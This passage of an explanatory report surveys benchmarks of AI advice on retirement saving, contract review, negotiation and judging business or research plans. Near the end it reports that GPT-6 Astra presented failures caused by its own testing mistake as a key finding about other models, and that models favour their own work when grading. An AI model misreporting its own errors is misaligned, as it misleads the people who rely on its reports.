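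GPT-5.2's advice also rarely included rebalancing. If the couple with $60,000 put 60% into stocks and 40% into bonds, and stocks then rose by 30% while bonds stayed flat, stocks would make up 66% of the total. The couple would have to move $4,320 into bonds to return to the risk they chose. GPT-5.2's recommended portfolios drifted almost one for one with the market, while an earlier study found that real households undo about half of the drift. The model's advice tended to be about where to put new savings and to leave existing ones alone, even when the economists included people's current holdings in the information they gave it.

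A better prompt fixed some of these problems, though few people would know to write one. The economists' prompt stated the person's full finances, set out assumptions about returns and taxes, and told GPT-5.2 to act as a professional adviser trained in life-cycle planning. Compared with the advice for ordinary users, saving rates and withdrawals clustered less around the usual rules, spending was smoother, and *β* fell to 0.99, but the portfolios still drifted.

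GPT-5.2 is no longer new, but the main results were similar for Gemini 3 Flash and the more recent GPT-5.6 Terra. The simulation compared GPT-5.2 with ordinary people, a third of whom owned no stocks. A King's College London study compared models with professionals who were advising wealthy clients, and found that most models chose safer portfolios than the professionals did. It estimated that this caution could cost an investor up to £42,000 for every £100,000 invested over 20 years. The two findings are compatible because the same advice can be bolder than what most people do and more cautious than what a professional would suggest.

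### Why the prompts lead to different wealth

The economists also ran the simulation with prompts from only one group at a time. The simulated people had about 5% more wealth at 60 with men's prompts than with women's. The gaps were similar between prompts from people who knew more and less about finance, and between prompts from people who had and had not used AI for financial guidance before. All three gaps were roughly 4% to 6%, or $20,000 to $30,000 if the wealthier group had $500,000.

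These gaps come from what people ask and how they describe themselves. They do not come from differences in pay, because the simulation replaces the figures in each prompt. GPT-5.2 recommended fewer stocks when prompts came from women or from people with less financial knowledge, and lower saving rates when they came from people who had not used AI for this before.

To find out whether the model also treated men and women differently, the economists took prompts that did not reveal the writer's gender and added labels such as "I am a man" at random. Write *A*(prompts, label) for the average share that the model recommends putting into diversified stock funds. The gap between men and women then splits into two parts:

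*A*(men's, man) − *A*(women's, woman) = [*A*(men's, man) − *A*(women's, man)] + [*A*(women's, man) − *A*(women's, woman)]

The first bracket, where only the prompts differ, accounts for about two-thirds of the gap, and the second, where only the label differs, accounts for about one-third. For individual stocks and cryptocurrency, the whole gap came from the prompts. Race labels made essentially no difference.

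The third that comes from the label is hard to defend, but the other two-thirds may be partly reasonable. If women more often write that they want to avoid losses, a good adviser would recommend fewer stocks. More wealth at 60 is also not necessarily better if it comes from taking more risk. But if a woman's prompt differs only in being vaguer or less confident, she may get advice that doesn't suit her, and she won't be able to tell that from the answer.

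### Sound principles and wrong limits

A question from the September 2025 Which? test helps reconcile the simulation with the high error rates. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* reports that the testers asked how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance in an Isa, a British account whose returns are tax-free. The allowance was actually £20,000. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected the mistake, while ChatGPT and Copilot missed it and explained how to invest the full £25,000.

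Suppose a chatbot told this saver to keep an emergency fund and put the rest into a cheap diversified fund inside the Isa. That advice would score well in the simulation, which divides money among four kinds of asset and has no accounts with annual limits, so the extra £5,000 would not affect the result. The same answer would fail on Saturn because one required figure is wrong. Neither score alone would show that the investment is sensible but £5,000 of it has to go outside the Isa.

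One plausible reason why models do better on principles than on limits is that principles vary less between years and countries. Advice to diversify is much the same in the many texts that give it, but a tax allowance may change with every budget, so a model's training text can contain many old figures for each current one. This would explain the outdated capital gains rates and the American answers to British questions, but not most of the failures in Saturn's test, where models more often left something out.

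Models have sometimes got financial principles wrong too. In the March 2025 test, all four treated buying a home to live in as purely a cost and ignored the rent the owner would save. They calculated first-year returns of −6.7% to −16.3%, which would make buying a home look like a mistake for almost anyone.

The Isa question is also the closest in these tests to a request for criticism, because it contains a plan with a known flaw. Three of the five chatbots found it. One question is far too few to estimate how often chatbots catch such flaws, and estimating how often they raise false alarms would require a matching question with the correct allowance. A chatbot that sounds right about asset allocation could still miss an error like this one, so a saver should check every limit, rate and deadline on an official website, including any the chatbot has not mentioned.

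### Guessing

Looking everything up is more important because a chatbot usually gives no sign that its answer about a rule is unreliable. Randall notes that the wrong answers in Saturn's test were as fluent and authoritative as the correct ones.

The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in which models can decline to answer. To measure how readily a model guesses, the firm takes the questions the model did not answer correctly and counts how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

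Artificial Analysis calls this share the "hallucination rate", but it is not the share of all answers that are wrong. If *a* is the share of questions a model answers correctly and *g* is its guessing rate, then

P(wrong, given an answer) = (1 − *a*)*g* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*g*)

Suppose two models each know the answers to half the questions, and all their guesses are wrong. If the first guesses 60% of the time when it doesn't know, 37.5% of its answers are wrong. If the second guesses only 10% of the time, 9% of its answers are wrong, but it declines to answer 45% of the questions. Greater knowledge also reduces the share of wrong answers. If the first model knew 80% of the answers and guessed at the same rate, only 13% of its answers would be wrong.

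A low guessing rate would make a chatbot safer to ask about the Isa allowance, because it would be more likely to state that it lacks the current figure. A low rate would help much less with omissions. If the chatbot leaves out a deadline, there is no guess to avoid, and a saver who has never heard of the deadline won't know to ask about it.

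## Tests of contract review

Tests of contract review measure how well a model handles a document rather than how much it can recall, because the contract contains most of the information the model needs. A tenant can paste in the whole lease, whereas a saver who asks about a tax allowance depends on the model's own knowledge. Contract review covers at least four tasks, and a model can be good at one and poor at another.

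### One clause, four tasks

Suppose the tenant's lease contains this clause:

> 14\. If the Tenant leaves before the end of the term, the Tenant shall pay the rent for the remaining months, except as provided in Schedule B.

The lease has no Schedule B. The rent is $1,200 a month for two years, and the tenant's employer may move him to another city after eight months.

| Task | A good result | A mistake |
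| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding the clause | The model points to clause 14 when he asks about leaving early. | It replies that the lease does not cover this. |
| Reading it correctly | He would owe 16 months' rent, or $19,200, unless the exception applies. | It leaves out the exception. |
| Noticing what is missing or contradictory | Schedule B is missing, so he cannot tell what the exception is. | It treats the lease as complete. |
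| Judging what it means for this client | Because he may have to move, he should negotiate this clause before he signs. | It mentions clause 14 briefly, after a long warning about bicycles in the hallway. |

A tester can mark the first task by comparing highlighted passages, but marking the last one requires judging what matters to this tenant, and good lawyers may disagree about that.

### Finding the clause

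Two studies tested this task on CUAD, a public collection of 510 American commercial contracts. Law students, supervised by experienced lawyers, had marked passages containing 41 types of clause, such as renewal terms and limits on liability. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 102 of these contracts. For each type of clause, the model had to copy out the relevant sentences or answer "no related clause". About 30% of the 4,128 questions had a clause to find. *LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) ran a similar test on all 510 contracts, testing each of four models three times.

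| Model | Study | Missed clauses that were there | "Found" clauses that were not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | ContractEval | 7% | about 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | ContractEval | 2.5% | about 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ContractEval | 1% | about 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | LegalHalluLens | 12% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | LegalHalluLens | 4.5% | 19% |
| Qwen3-32B | LegalHalluLens | 11% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | LegalHalluLens | 18% | 8% |

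ContractEval does not report this rate directly, so the approximate figures are estimates from its accuracy scores. Within each study, the models that missed the fewest clauses also reported the most clauses that were not there. The most extreme was Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, which never wrongly answered "no related clause". Its scores imply that it copied out some text in roughly 85% of the cases where the contract had no such clause.

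Several other open models had the opposite problem. One compressed version of Alibaba's Qwen3 8B answered "no related clause" for 31% of the clauses that were there. This matters because law firms often prefer small open models, which they can run without sending a client's documents to another company.

Finding part of a relevant passage is also easier than finding all of it. ContractEval counted an answer as correct only if it covered the whole marked passage, and the scores imply that the four commercial models did this for only about 60% to 70% of the clauses. An answer that quoted clause 14 without its last six words would rightly fail, because those words contain the exception.

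Performance also depended heavily on the type of clause. GPT-4.1 mini did very well at finding which state's law governs a contract. It scored close to zero at finding clauses on unlimited liability and on the notice a party must give to stop a contract from renewing. These clauses are rarer, but overlooking one can cost far more than overlooking the governing law. A tenant who overlooks the notice clause in his lease could owe another year's rent.

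The tenant can catch a clause the model invented more easily than one it missed. He can ask the model for the clause's exact words and search the lease for them, but he has to read the lease himself to find a missed clause.

### Reading it correctly

Yadav and Gurugubelli also checked the wording of the clauses the models did find. They report that 51% to 57% of the extracts contradicted the human annotation. The rate was 67% to 74% for clauses about quantities, such as caps on liability, 65% to 74% for rights and obligations, and 29% to 35% for dates and durations.

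These results do not show that models misread most of the numbers in a contract. The judge was another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was instructed to fail an extract if it omitted or added any exception or condition. No lawyer checked its verdicts. Between 62% and 71% of the failures were mismatches of scope, in which the extract captured a different aspect of the clause from the annotation. For GPT-5.2, about another 26% were missing or added conditions. That leaves at most 12% of its failures, or about 6% of the clauses it found, for everything else, including wrong amounts and wrong dates.

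Missing and added conditions are more worrying. In 24% of its failures, Qwen3-32B left out a condition that was in the contract. GPT-5.2 more often did the reverse, and 21% of its failures added a condition that was not there. The two models had almost the same overall failure rate, so comparing only that rate would hide this difference.

Yadav and Gurugubelli suggest that added conditions are safer where a missed obligation would be costly, because a reviewer can see them and reject them. This assumes the reviewer compares the answer with the contract. Suppose the tenant read in a model's answer that he owes the remaining rent only if the landlord cannot find another tenant. Clause 14 contains no such condition, so if he relied on the answer, he would sign a much harsher lease than he thought.

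A second round of AI checking fixed only some of these errors. Yadav and Gurugubelli had several copies of a small Google model challenge and defend each extract from 120 contracts. Invented clauses fell from 524 to 287, but extracts with wrong content fell only from 642 to 641. The checking copies had learned the same expectations as the copy that made the mistake. A tenant who asks the same chatbot to check its answer may therefore get rid of an invented clause but keep a misread one.

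A simpler test gives a better idea of how often current models misunderstand a contract. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models on 123 contracts from a collection of mainly non-disclosure agreements. For each contract, the models judged whether it supported, contradicted or did not mention each of 17 statements, for instance that the recipient may copy confidential information. Always answering "supported" would have been right 46% of the time.

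Nine language models answered between 74% and 83% of short questions about a contract correctly when given its full text. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 83.2%, and GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Astra were all within 1.5 points of it. Even these strong models got roughly one answer in six wrong, though human annotators wrote the answer key and some of the answers marked wrong may be defensible. GPT-6 Astra cost about 68 times as much per contract as Gemini 3.5 Flash and was no more accurate.

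Zhang and colleagues also tested whether asking again helps. They took one statement from each of 93 contracts and asked four systems about it 12 times, varying what else was in the request. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same answer all 12 times for 76 of the statements, and 70 of those answers were right. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so for 77 statements, and 66 of those answers were right. Taking the majority of three answers raised or lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point. If the tenant gets the same reading of clause 14 in several conversations, there is still perhaps a one in ten chance that it is wrong.

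The form of the request mattered more for some models than others. In a smaller comparison, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered all 17 questions about a contract, giving the answer being studied either first or last. Moving that answer from first to last changed it in 14 of 90 cases, 12 of them for the worse. The same move changed only three of Claude Sonnet 5's answers. It seems sensible, at least with a small model, to ask the most important question separately.

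### Noticing what is missing or contradictory

A model can't quote a term that isn't in the contract, so it has to know what should be there. The missing Schedule B is fairly easy to notice because clause 14 refers to it. It is harder to notice that the lease doesn't require the landlord to look for a new tenant, because the reader has to know that many leases deal with this or that local law may require it. General expectations about contracts misled models when Arbel and Hoffman hid unusual terms, but the same expectations should help models notice missing terms.

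Such gaps can be expensive. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) cites the American case *Perini Corp. v. Greate Bay Hotel & Casino*, in which the contract lacked a waiver of consequential damages (indirect losses such as lost profits). The omission led to a liability of $14.5 million, more than 20 times the fee for the work.

Roy Choudhury and colleagues tested whether models notice such flaws by having an AI model plant them in real contracts, producing over 7,500 altered versions. The flaws were ambiguities, omissions, inconsistent terms, broken structure and contradictions. Some conflicted with another part of the contract, and others with the law. In one example, the model replaced a supplier's promise that it "shall deliver" goods to a specification with a promise that it "shall make every effort" to do so. Three language-technology researchers checked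 a quarter of the flaws and accepted almost 99% of them.

Four models then had to answer yes or no to whether a contract contained any discrepancy. About half of the contracts were unaltered originals. These are the results for omissions that created a problem within the contract itself, using the CUAD contracts:

| Model | Altered contracts flagged | Original contracts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
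| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | about 95% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72% | about 73% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | about 88% |
| GPT-4o mini | 49% | about 81% |

The second column is calculated from the study's reported accuracy, precision and hit rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash objected to nearly every contract, so its objections did not help distinguish altered contracts from originals. Two of the other models flagged the originals more often than the altered versions, which is hard to explain.

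The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. A long commercial contract probably contains a few real ambiguities before anyone adds one for a test, so some of the warnings counted as false alarms may have been correct. The models are also small and old by now.

Roy Choudhury and colleagues also asked the models to quote each flaw and explain it. When shown one worked example, the models missed fewer flaws but invented more. AI judges gave the explanations about 4 out of 5 for clarity but around 2 for completeness. When a flaw conflicted with a law, even the best model named the right law less than 14% of the time. The tenant should therefore be suspicious of a clear explanation of why a clause is illegal until he has looked up the law it cites.

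### Judging what it means for the client

Clause 14 could cost this tenant $19,200 because he might move out within two years, though it is harmless to a tenant who is certain to stay that long. A reviewer who correctly finds, reads and questions the clause still has to connect it to this tenant's possible move.

Shin (2026), in *XLaw-JP-27B*, tested how well models review contract clauses in Japanese. The Japan Patent Office and the economy ministry publish model contracts with a commentary that explains why each clause matters. Shin gave models a business scenario and one clause from the other side, and asked them to act as counsel for a start-up by listing the risks, suggesting points to negotiate and rewriting the clause. Each review's score was the share of points from the official commentary that it covered. A typical clause had three to six points.

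Claude Opus 5.5 covered 48% of the points that the official experts thought a client should hear about a clause. The open models, which had between 12 and 33 billion parameters, covered 17% to 27%. Opus did much better on other legal tasks. In 2026 it scored 171 out of 175 on the multiple-choice part of the Japanese bar exam, while successful human candidates averaged about 126. When it drafted whole contracts from a list of required terms, it implemented 98% of them. So a model that knows the law very well and can draft a contract to order may still leave out about half of what the experts would tell a client about a clause.

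The 48% measures coverage of the points in the commentary, not accuracy. A review got no credit for a sound objection that the commentary does not mention, and the test did not count false alarms. Opus also wrote the checklists from the commentary and graded the answers, including its own, so its score may be too high. No lawyer took the test, and a lawyer who had not read the commentary might not have covered much more.

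One of Shin's examples shows a poor review of a licence clause that restricted how a company could use another firm's trademark. According to the commentary, if the company misuses the mark, anyone can ask for the registration to be cancelled, which would hurt the owner. Shin's own small model warned about missing royalties, an unclear term and weak quality control, which are common objections that would suit almost any licence. It covered one of the three expected points and missed the risk of cancellation, while Opus covered all three.

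Shin tried to improve the small model by teaching it to spot planted problems. This involved several steps:

1. Shin took 322 sound clauses from government model contracts and had the model plant one-sided problems in them, such as unlimited liability for one party or payment after more than 60 days. There were 26 types of problem.
2. The model reviewed each altered clause with a private note of the points that a good review should make.
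3. Shin kept the 373 reviews that covered every point, and trained the model on them together with earlier training material.

The trained model scored 24.2% on the points from the official commentary, up from 24.0% before training. After a second round, with 34 types of problem and 557 reviews, the score was 24.0%.

Shin concludes that skill at spotting planted problems does not carry over to finding the points made in the commentary. This is because a planted problem is visible in the clause itself to anyone who knows the type, while the commentary is often about consequences specific to a start-up. A clause with ordinary-looking wording might deter a takeover or cause trouble when the company tries to list on a stock exchange.

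That explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not prove it. Shin does not report how well the trained model spotted new planted problems, so the model may not have learned the skill. A few hundred examples may also be too few, and a much larger model such as Opus might respond differently. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a high hit rate on planted flaws as a measure of how well a model advises clients. In the tenant's case, a model might recognise a one-sided penalty every time but fail to connect clause 14 to his job.

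#### Negotiating over several rounds

Lawyers usually respond to a contract by redlining it, or marking the changes they want in the text. The law firm Crosby and the company micro1 tested four models on redlining in RedlineBench. Artificial Lawyer's *Crosby Starts Contract Benchmark, Launches Agent Research Group* (2026) dates the benchmark to June. It also reports that Crosby was starting a research group for legal AI agents, so the firm has a commercial interest in the subject.

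RedlineBench simulates three deals between a young software company and much larger customers, with four rounds of changes in each. At every stage, practising lawyers made their own changes and wrote down what a good response had to achieve. The models worked on the same documents with a guide to their side's priorities. Three AI judges then decided by majority vote whether the models' responses met each of the lawyers' criteria.

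| Model | Overall score | Opening round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.5% | 30.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.3% | 22.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 45.1% | 21.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.4% | 17.9% |

The opening round is the most relevant to a tenant with a new lease, because nobody has yet marked the disputed clauses. The models did far worse there than in later rounds, where they mostly scored between 50% and 60%. The lawyers agreed most in the opening round about which issues mattered, so differences in their preferences don't explain the gap. On the issues with the strongest agreement, the models' scores fell to between 30% and 40%.

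The models also accepted too many of the other side's changes. They accepted 80% to 99% of the changes that the lawyers considered acceptable, but pushed back on only 6% to 50% of those that the lawyers thought should be rejected. The instructions in the third deal encouraged this, because the small company had to win the contract, but the gap was also large in the other two deals. A model that helps the tenant negotiate may therefore find the penalty in clause 14, propose a good alternative and then give in when the landlord refuses.

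Lawyers also made smaller edits, averaging 101 characters compared with 318 to 518 for the models, which tended to replace whole passages. If a tenant adds "up to a maximum of two months" to clause 14, the landlord can see the request at a glance. He has to work out what else has changed if a model rewrites the entire clause.

RedlineBench used real lawyers' work as its standard but does not report how one lawyer would score on another's criteria, so a score of 50.5% does not mean half as good as a lawyer. All the contracts were business software deals, and the results may not apply to other contracts, such as a standard lease that a landlord may refuse to negotiate at all.

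### Comparisons with lawyers

*Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023) is an early direct comparison from Onit, a company that sells legal software. Junior lawyers, outsourced contract reviewers and several models checked each of ten procurement contracts from the United States and New Zealand against a list of standards. The majority view of senior lawyers served as the answer key.

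| Reviewer | Issues detected | Reported issues that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 91% | 84% |
| Junior lawyers | 85% | 88% |
| Outsourced reviewers | 82% | 93% |

By this measure, GPT-4 was about as good as a junior lawyer. It was also much faster and, by the study's estimate, cost 99.97% less. All the reviewers had more trouble pointing to the right place in the contract. GPT-4 located 58% of the issues, the junior lawyers 54% and the outsourced reviewers 67%.

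Ten contracts were far too few to support Onit's conclusion that "the era of LLM dominance" in contract review had arrived. The reviewers also had a list of what to look for, so the study did not test the part of the job that models did worst in RedlineBench. The senior lawyers agreed with one another less than the junior lawyers did, so the answer key was uncertain. The study is now mainly of historical interest, but if junior lawyers overlook 15% of issues even with a checklist, a model can be useful without being perfect.

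*AI Tools Sometimes Better Than Human Lawyers* (Artificial Lawyer, 2025) reports on a later study of drafting, in which experienced lawyers produced a reliable first draft in 56.7% of the tasks and several AI tools did as well or better. *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (Ambrogi, 2025) concludes that AI is best suited to routine, low-risk drafting and that complex negotiations still need people. This fits Shin's results, in which Opus was much better at drafting than at reviewing.

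*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) reports the comparison most favourable to AI. Sixteen American law professors wrote 40 questions of the kind students ask in a contracts course, and then wrote short answers. The AI systems were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, according to ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds*. The professors then made 2,918 comparisons between pairs of answers without knowing who had written them.

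The professors preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's in about 75% of comparisons. They flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful, compared with 12% of their colleagues' answers. The researchers had matched the AI answers to the human ones in length and structure, so length does not explain the preference. The AI performed about as well as the best professor in the group, and so noticeably better than the typical one.

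These results are impressive, but they do not show that AI reviews contracts better than lawyers do. A student might ask, "Can a landlord claim the remaining rent if the tenant leaves early?" The question already identifies the issue, and a good answer explains the general rule. When our tenant asks whether his lease is safe to sign, the reviewer has the additional work of finding clause 14 among dozens of others, noticing that Schedule B is missing and learning that the tenant may have to move.

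"Harmful" also had a narrower meaning than it would for a client. According to Stanford University's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study*, the professors judged whether an answer might mislead or confuse students. A misleading answer can do more harm to a tenant, who may owe $19,200 after signing, than to a student, who can ask again. Professors may also prefer an answer because it is clear and well organised, and in the CLAUSE test clarity was the models' strongest point when their explanations were incomplete. Julian Nyarko, who led the study, says the researchers are not calling for wholesale adoption of AI tutors.

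A better comparison would give current models and several independent lawyers the same leases, some with a harmful clause and some without, and a description of each tenant. A separate group of lawyers would agree in advance on what each tenant needed to know. The researchers could then report hits and false alarms for both the models and the lawyers. The comparison would not settle who may see the lease or who pays for a mistake.

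### Benchmarks from vendors

Companies that sell contract-review software publish many of the newest comparisons, and their own products tend to win. LegalOn's *The Contract Review Benchmark 2026* (2026) had an AI judge compare unlabelled reviews from LegalOn's product and from general models. It ran each comparison twice, in both orders, because AI judges can favour whichever answer comes first. These precautions are sensible, but the result shows only which review the judge preferred. A ratio of 1.8 means it preferred LegalOn's review 18 times for every 10 times it preferred the other. The judge can prefer one review even if both missed the same penalty clause.

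Ivo, another vendor, had practising lawyers judge a test in which its product beat Claude on 19 contract reviews, according to BriefGlance's *Legal AI Showdown*. A human lawyer took about ten hours over the same reviews, while Ivo's product averaged under three minutes per contract. One lawyer can't represent the profession, and 19 reviews are too few to show how often either product misses a rare clause. A vendor also chooses the contracts, the competing models and their instructions, and decides whether to publish the result. Before relying on such a result, a buyer should ask how many harmful clauses the product missed and how many sound ones it flagged.

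## Tests of judgement where the outcome is not yet known

The wording of a lease settles most questions about what the tenant would owe, but no one can yet know whether the baker's plan will work or the couple's fund will do well. Researchers test a model on questions of this second kind by comparing its judgements with those of experts, or by scoring its forecasts once the outcomes are known. Experts can be wrong, though. Outcomes can take years to arrive, so researchers often test forecasts on past cases, whose outcomes may already be in the model's training data.

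### Agreement with experts

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models can tell good research proposals from weaker ones. The proposals were about AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. The researchers built the test in three steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in reply to 45 questions. One question asked what research would help when a model's defences pass every test but fail against new attacks.
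2. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four of them assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
3. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals where a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored one at least two points above the other. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

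A model had to say which proposal in each pair the researcher preferred, so guessing would get 50% right. Claude Fable 5 did best, with 60%, but the margin of error was about ten points, so its score was only just distinguishable from guessing. The other models' scores were not distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

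The estimate for people is 77%, but nobody took the test the way the models did. For each proposal, Baig and colleagues randomly picked a score from one of the two researchers who had not discussed it with the first researcher, then checked whether the same proposal scored higher. Where the same other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, but this covers only 50 pairs.

These figures also make the experts look better than they are. The 92 pairs are the clear-cut ones, and the experts behind the 77% figure had discussed the proposals with a colleague, while the models judged alone. Before any discussion, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time on proposals written for the same question. After discussion, only the judgements they felt strongly confident about were clearly better than a coin toss, at 68%. If one experienced person mildly likes or dislikes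 the baker's plan, that opinion may not be reliable either.

Some of the models' mistakes had identifiable causes. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, although they, like the researchers, had been instructed not to. Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same set-up as the overall 60%, it got only about four right of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' average on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. A chatbot might make a similar mistake with business plans, favouring one that fills in every heading of a template over one that would make money.

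### When experts are not the standard

A model that disagrees with experts might still be right. *TasteVal* (2026) therefore scores research judgement by the results of experiments instead of expert opinion. The best models now exceed its human baseline, and GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest score.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, suspects that TasteVal tests experimental design more than taste, and that some of the answers may have leaked to the model. The first suspicion fits a finding in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026), which compared the newest models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

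If this carries over to business, a model would help more with how to run a bakery than with whether to open one. That is a guess, because research proposals are only partly like business plans. People judge both before the work begins, based on expectations that nobody can check yet, and experienced people disagree about both.

But research proposals are judged partly on novelty, which a bakery can do well without. The TASTE proposals all came from the same model, which had polished them, so they probably differed less in obvious ways than real business plans do. A bakery plan also has more to check, such as rents, prices and cash balances. Training text must contain far more about small shops than about AI safety research, which should help a model with the usual risks of a shop, though not necessarily with those of a particular one.

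The task also differs in form, because the baker usually brings one plan, not two. Baig and colleagues came closer to her situation by having models score proposals one at a time and then comparing the scores. Fable 5 got 58% right this way when it reasoned at length and 46% when it reasoned briefly. The other leading models did not reliably improve with more reasoning, so asking a chatbot to think harder about a plan may or may not help.

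### Models judging their own work

Many people who ask a chatbot to criticise a plan wrote it with the same chatbot. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (November 2026) reported on six models that did tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

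In an earlier round of the same project, a model misjudged its own work. Six models attempted 11 tasks in that round, from designing graphics to drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best-performing models met 65% of the requirements on average, and that the models did worse on open-ended tasks than on clearly defined ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although it had all the information it needed to notice that the mistake was its own.

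Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce a model's bias towards its own work and could make it worse. If the baker drafted her plan with Claude, it makes sense to ask a different company's model to criticise it. That removes only this bias, since both models' feedback may rest on the same assumptions about bakeries.

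### Scoring a forecast

The other substitute for an answer key is the outcome itself. If a model gives a probability, a tester can score it by the squared gap between the probability and what happened, as ConfidenceBench did for factual questions. Suppose two models say how likely the bakery is to survive its first winter:

| Forecast of survival | Score if it survives | Score if it closes |
| --- | --- | --- |
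| 80% | (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 | (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 |
| 50% | (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25 | (0 − 0.5)² = 0.25 |

If the bakery closes, the cautious model gets the lower, and therefore better, score. This doesn't prove that 80% was a bad forecast, because an 80% chance of survival still means that one in five such bakeries should close. Only the average score over many cases can show which model forecasts better. The baker has one case, so even after the winter she won't know whether the advice was good.

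Investors often need a yes or no instead of a probability. They have money for only a few companies, and backing a bad one costs more than most missed chances. Chen, Ternasky and colleagues (2025), in *VCBench*, therefore scored models' predictions of which start-up founders would succeed with a measure called F₀.₅. Let *P* be the share of the chosen founders who succeed, known as precision, and *R* the share of all successful founders whom the model chooses. Then

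F₀.₅ = 1.25*PR* / (0.25*P* + *R*)

The formula gives more weight to *P* than to *R*, but a model can't get a high score by making only a handful of safe choices. In this invented example, 100 of 1,000 founders succeed:

| Chosen | Of these, successful | *P* | *R* | F₀.₅ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 6 | 60% | 6% | 21% |
| 100 | 30 | 30% | 30% | 30% |

### Picking successful founders

Chen and colleagues gave nine models anonymised profiles of founders and compared the results with the records of venture capital investors. Choosing founders across the whole market gives a precision, or share of chosen founders who succeed, of 1.9% at the time a company starts. The start-up programme Y Combinator reaches 1.7 times that precision, about 3.2%, and the top investment firms reach 2.9 times, about 5.5%. Most of the models beat these human benchmarks. DeepSeek-V3 had more than six times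 the baseline precision, and GPT-4o had the highest F₀.₅, a score that combines precision and recall but gives precision more weight.

GPT-5's scores on the test show a serious limit to relying on a chatbot's verdict on a new business. *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) gives its precision as 59.0% and its F₀.₅ as 16.2%. Putting these into the formula gives an *R* of about 4%. GPT-5 was right about most of the few founders it chose, but it passed over roughly 96% of those who went on to succeed.

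A precision of 59% would be 31 times the market's 1.9%, which is hard to reconcile with the "more than six times" that Chen and colleagues highlight. The most likely explanation is that successes were much more common in the test than in the market. If one profile in ten were a success, GPT-5 would choose about seven of every 1,000 founders, and four of those seven would succeed. Of the 993 it rejected, 96 would also succeed. A rejected founder would therefore have a 9.7% chance of success, compared with 10% for all founders in the test.

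A yes from GPT-5 would therefore have been very useful, but a no would have been almost useless. People who ask an AI for the faults in a plan mostly get something like a no. If each rejection counts as an objection, GPT-5's false-alarm rate was about 96%, even though its precision was far above the market's.

A yes from GPT-5 would also be less likely to be right in the real market than in the test. If its error rates stayed the same and 1.9% of all founders succeeded, only about 20% of the founders it chose would succeed. That would still be well above the top firms' 5.5%, although the comparison is rough because founders also choose between investors, so investors can't back everyone they like.

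The models in these tests are old, and newer ones may do better. The test's design is a more lasting problem for the baker. The profiles covered education, past jobs and earlier companies that the founder had sold or taken public, but contained no plan to criticise. The test also defined success as something much rarer than staying in business, so a bakery that supported its owner comfortably for 30 years might well have counted as a failure. A field trial with Kenyan entrepreneurs is more relevant to the baker because it examined what happened to small businesses whose owners received AI advice.

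### Knowing the outcome already

Backtesting, which means testing a forecast on past cases, saves years of waiting, but a language model may have read about what happened next. If you ask a model to imagine that it is January 2020 and say whether the couple should keep $60,000 in stocks, it may warn them about a crash because it has read thousands of articles about the one that came that spring. Telling the model to ignore what it knows does not reliably fix this, because the articles have already shaped the weights that produce its answer.

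Simple arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Let *m* be the share of past cases whose outcome the model remembers and *s* its accuracy on the rest. If it always uses what it remembers, the backtest will show an accuracy of

*a* = *m* + (1 − *m*)*s*

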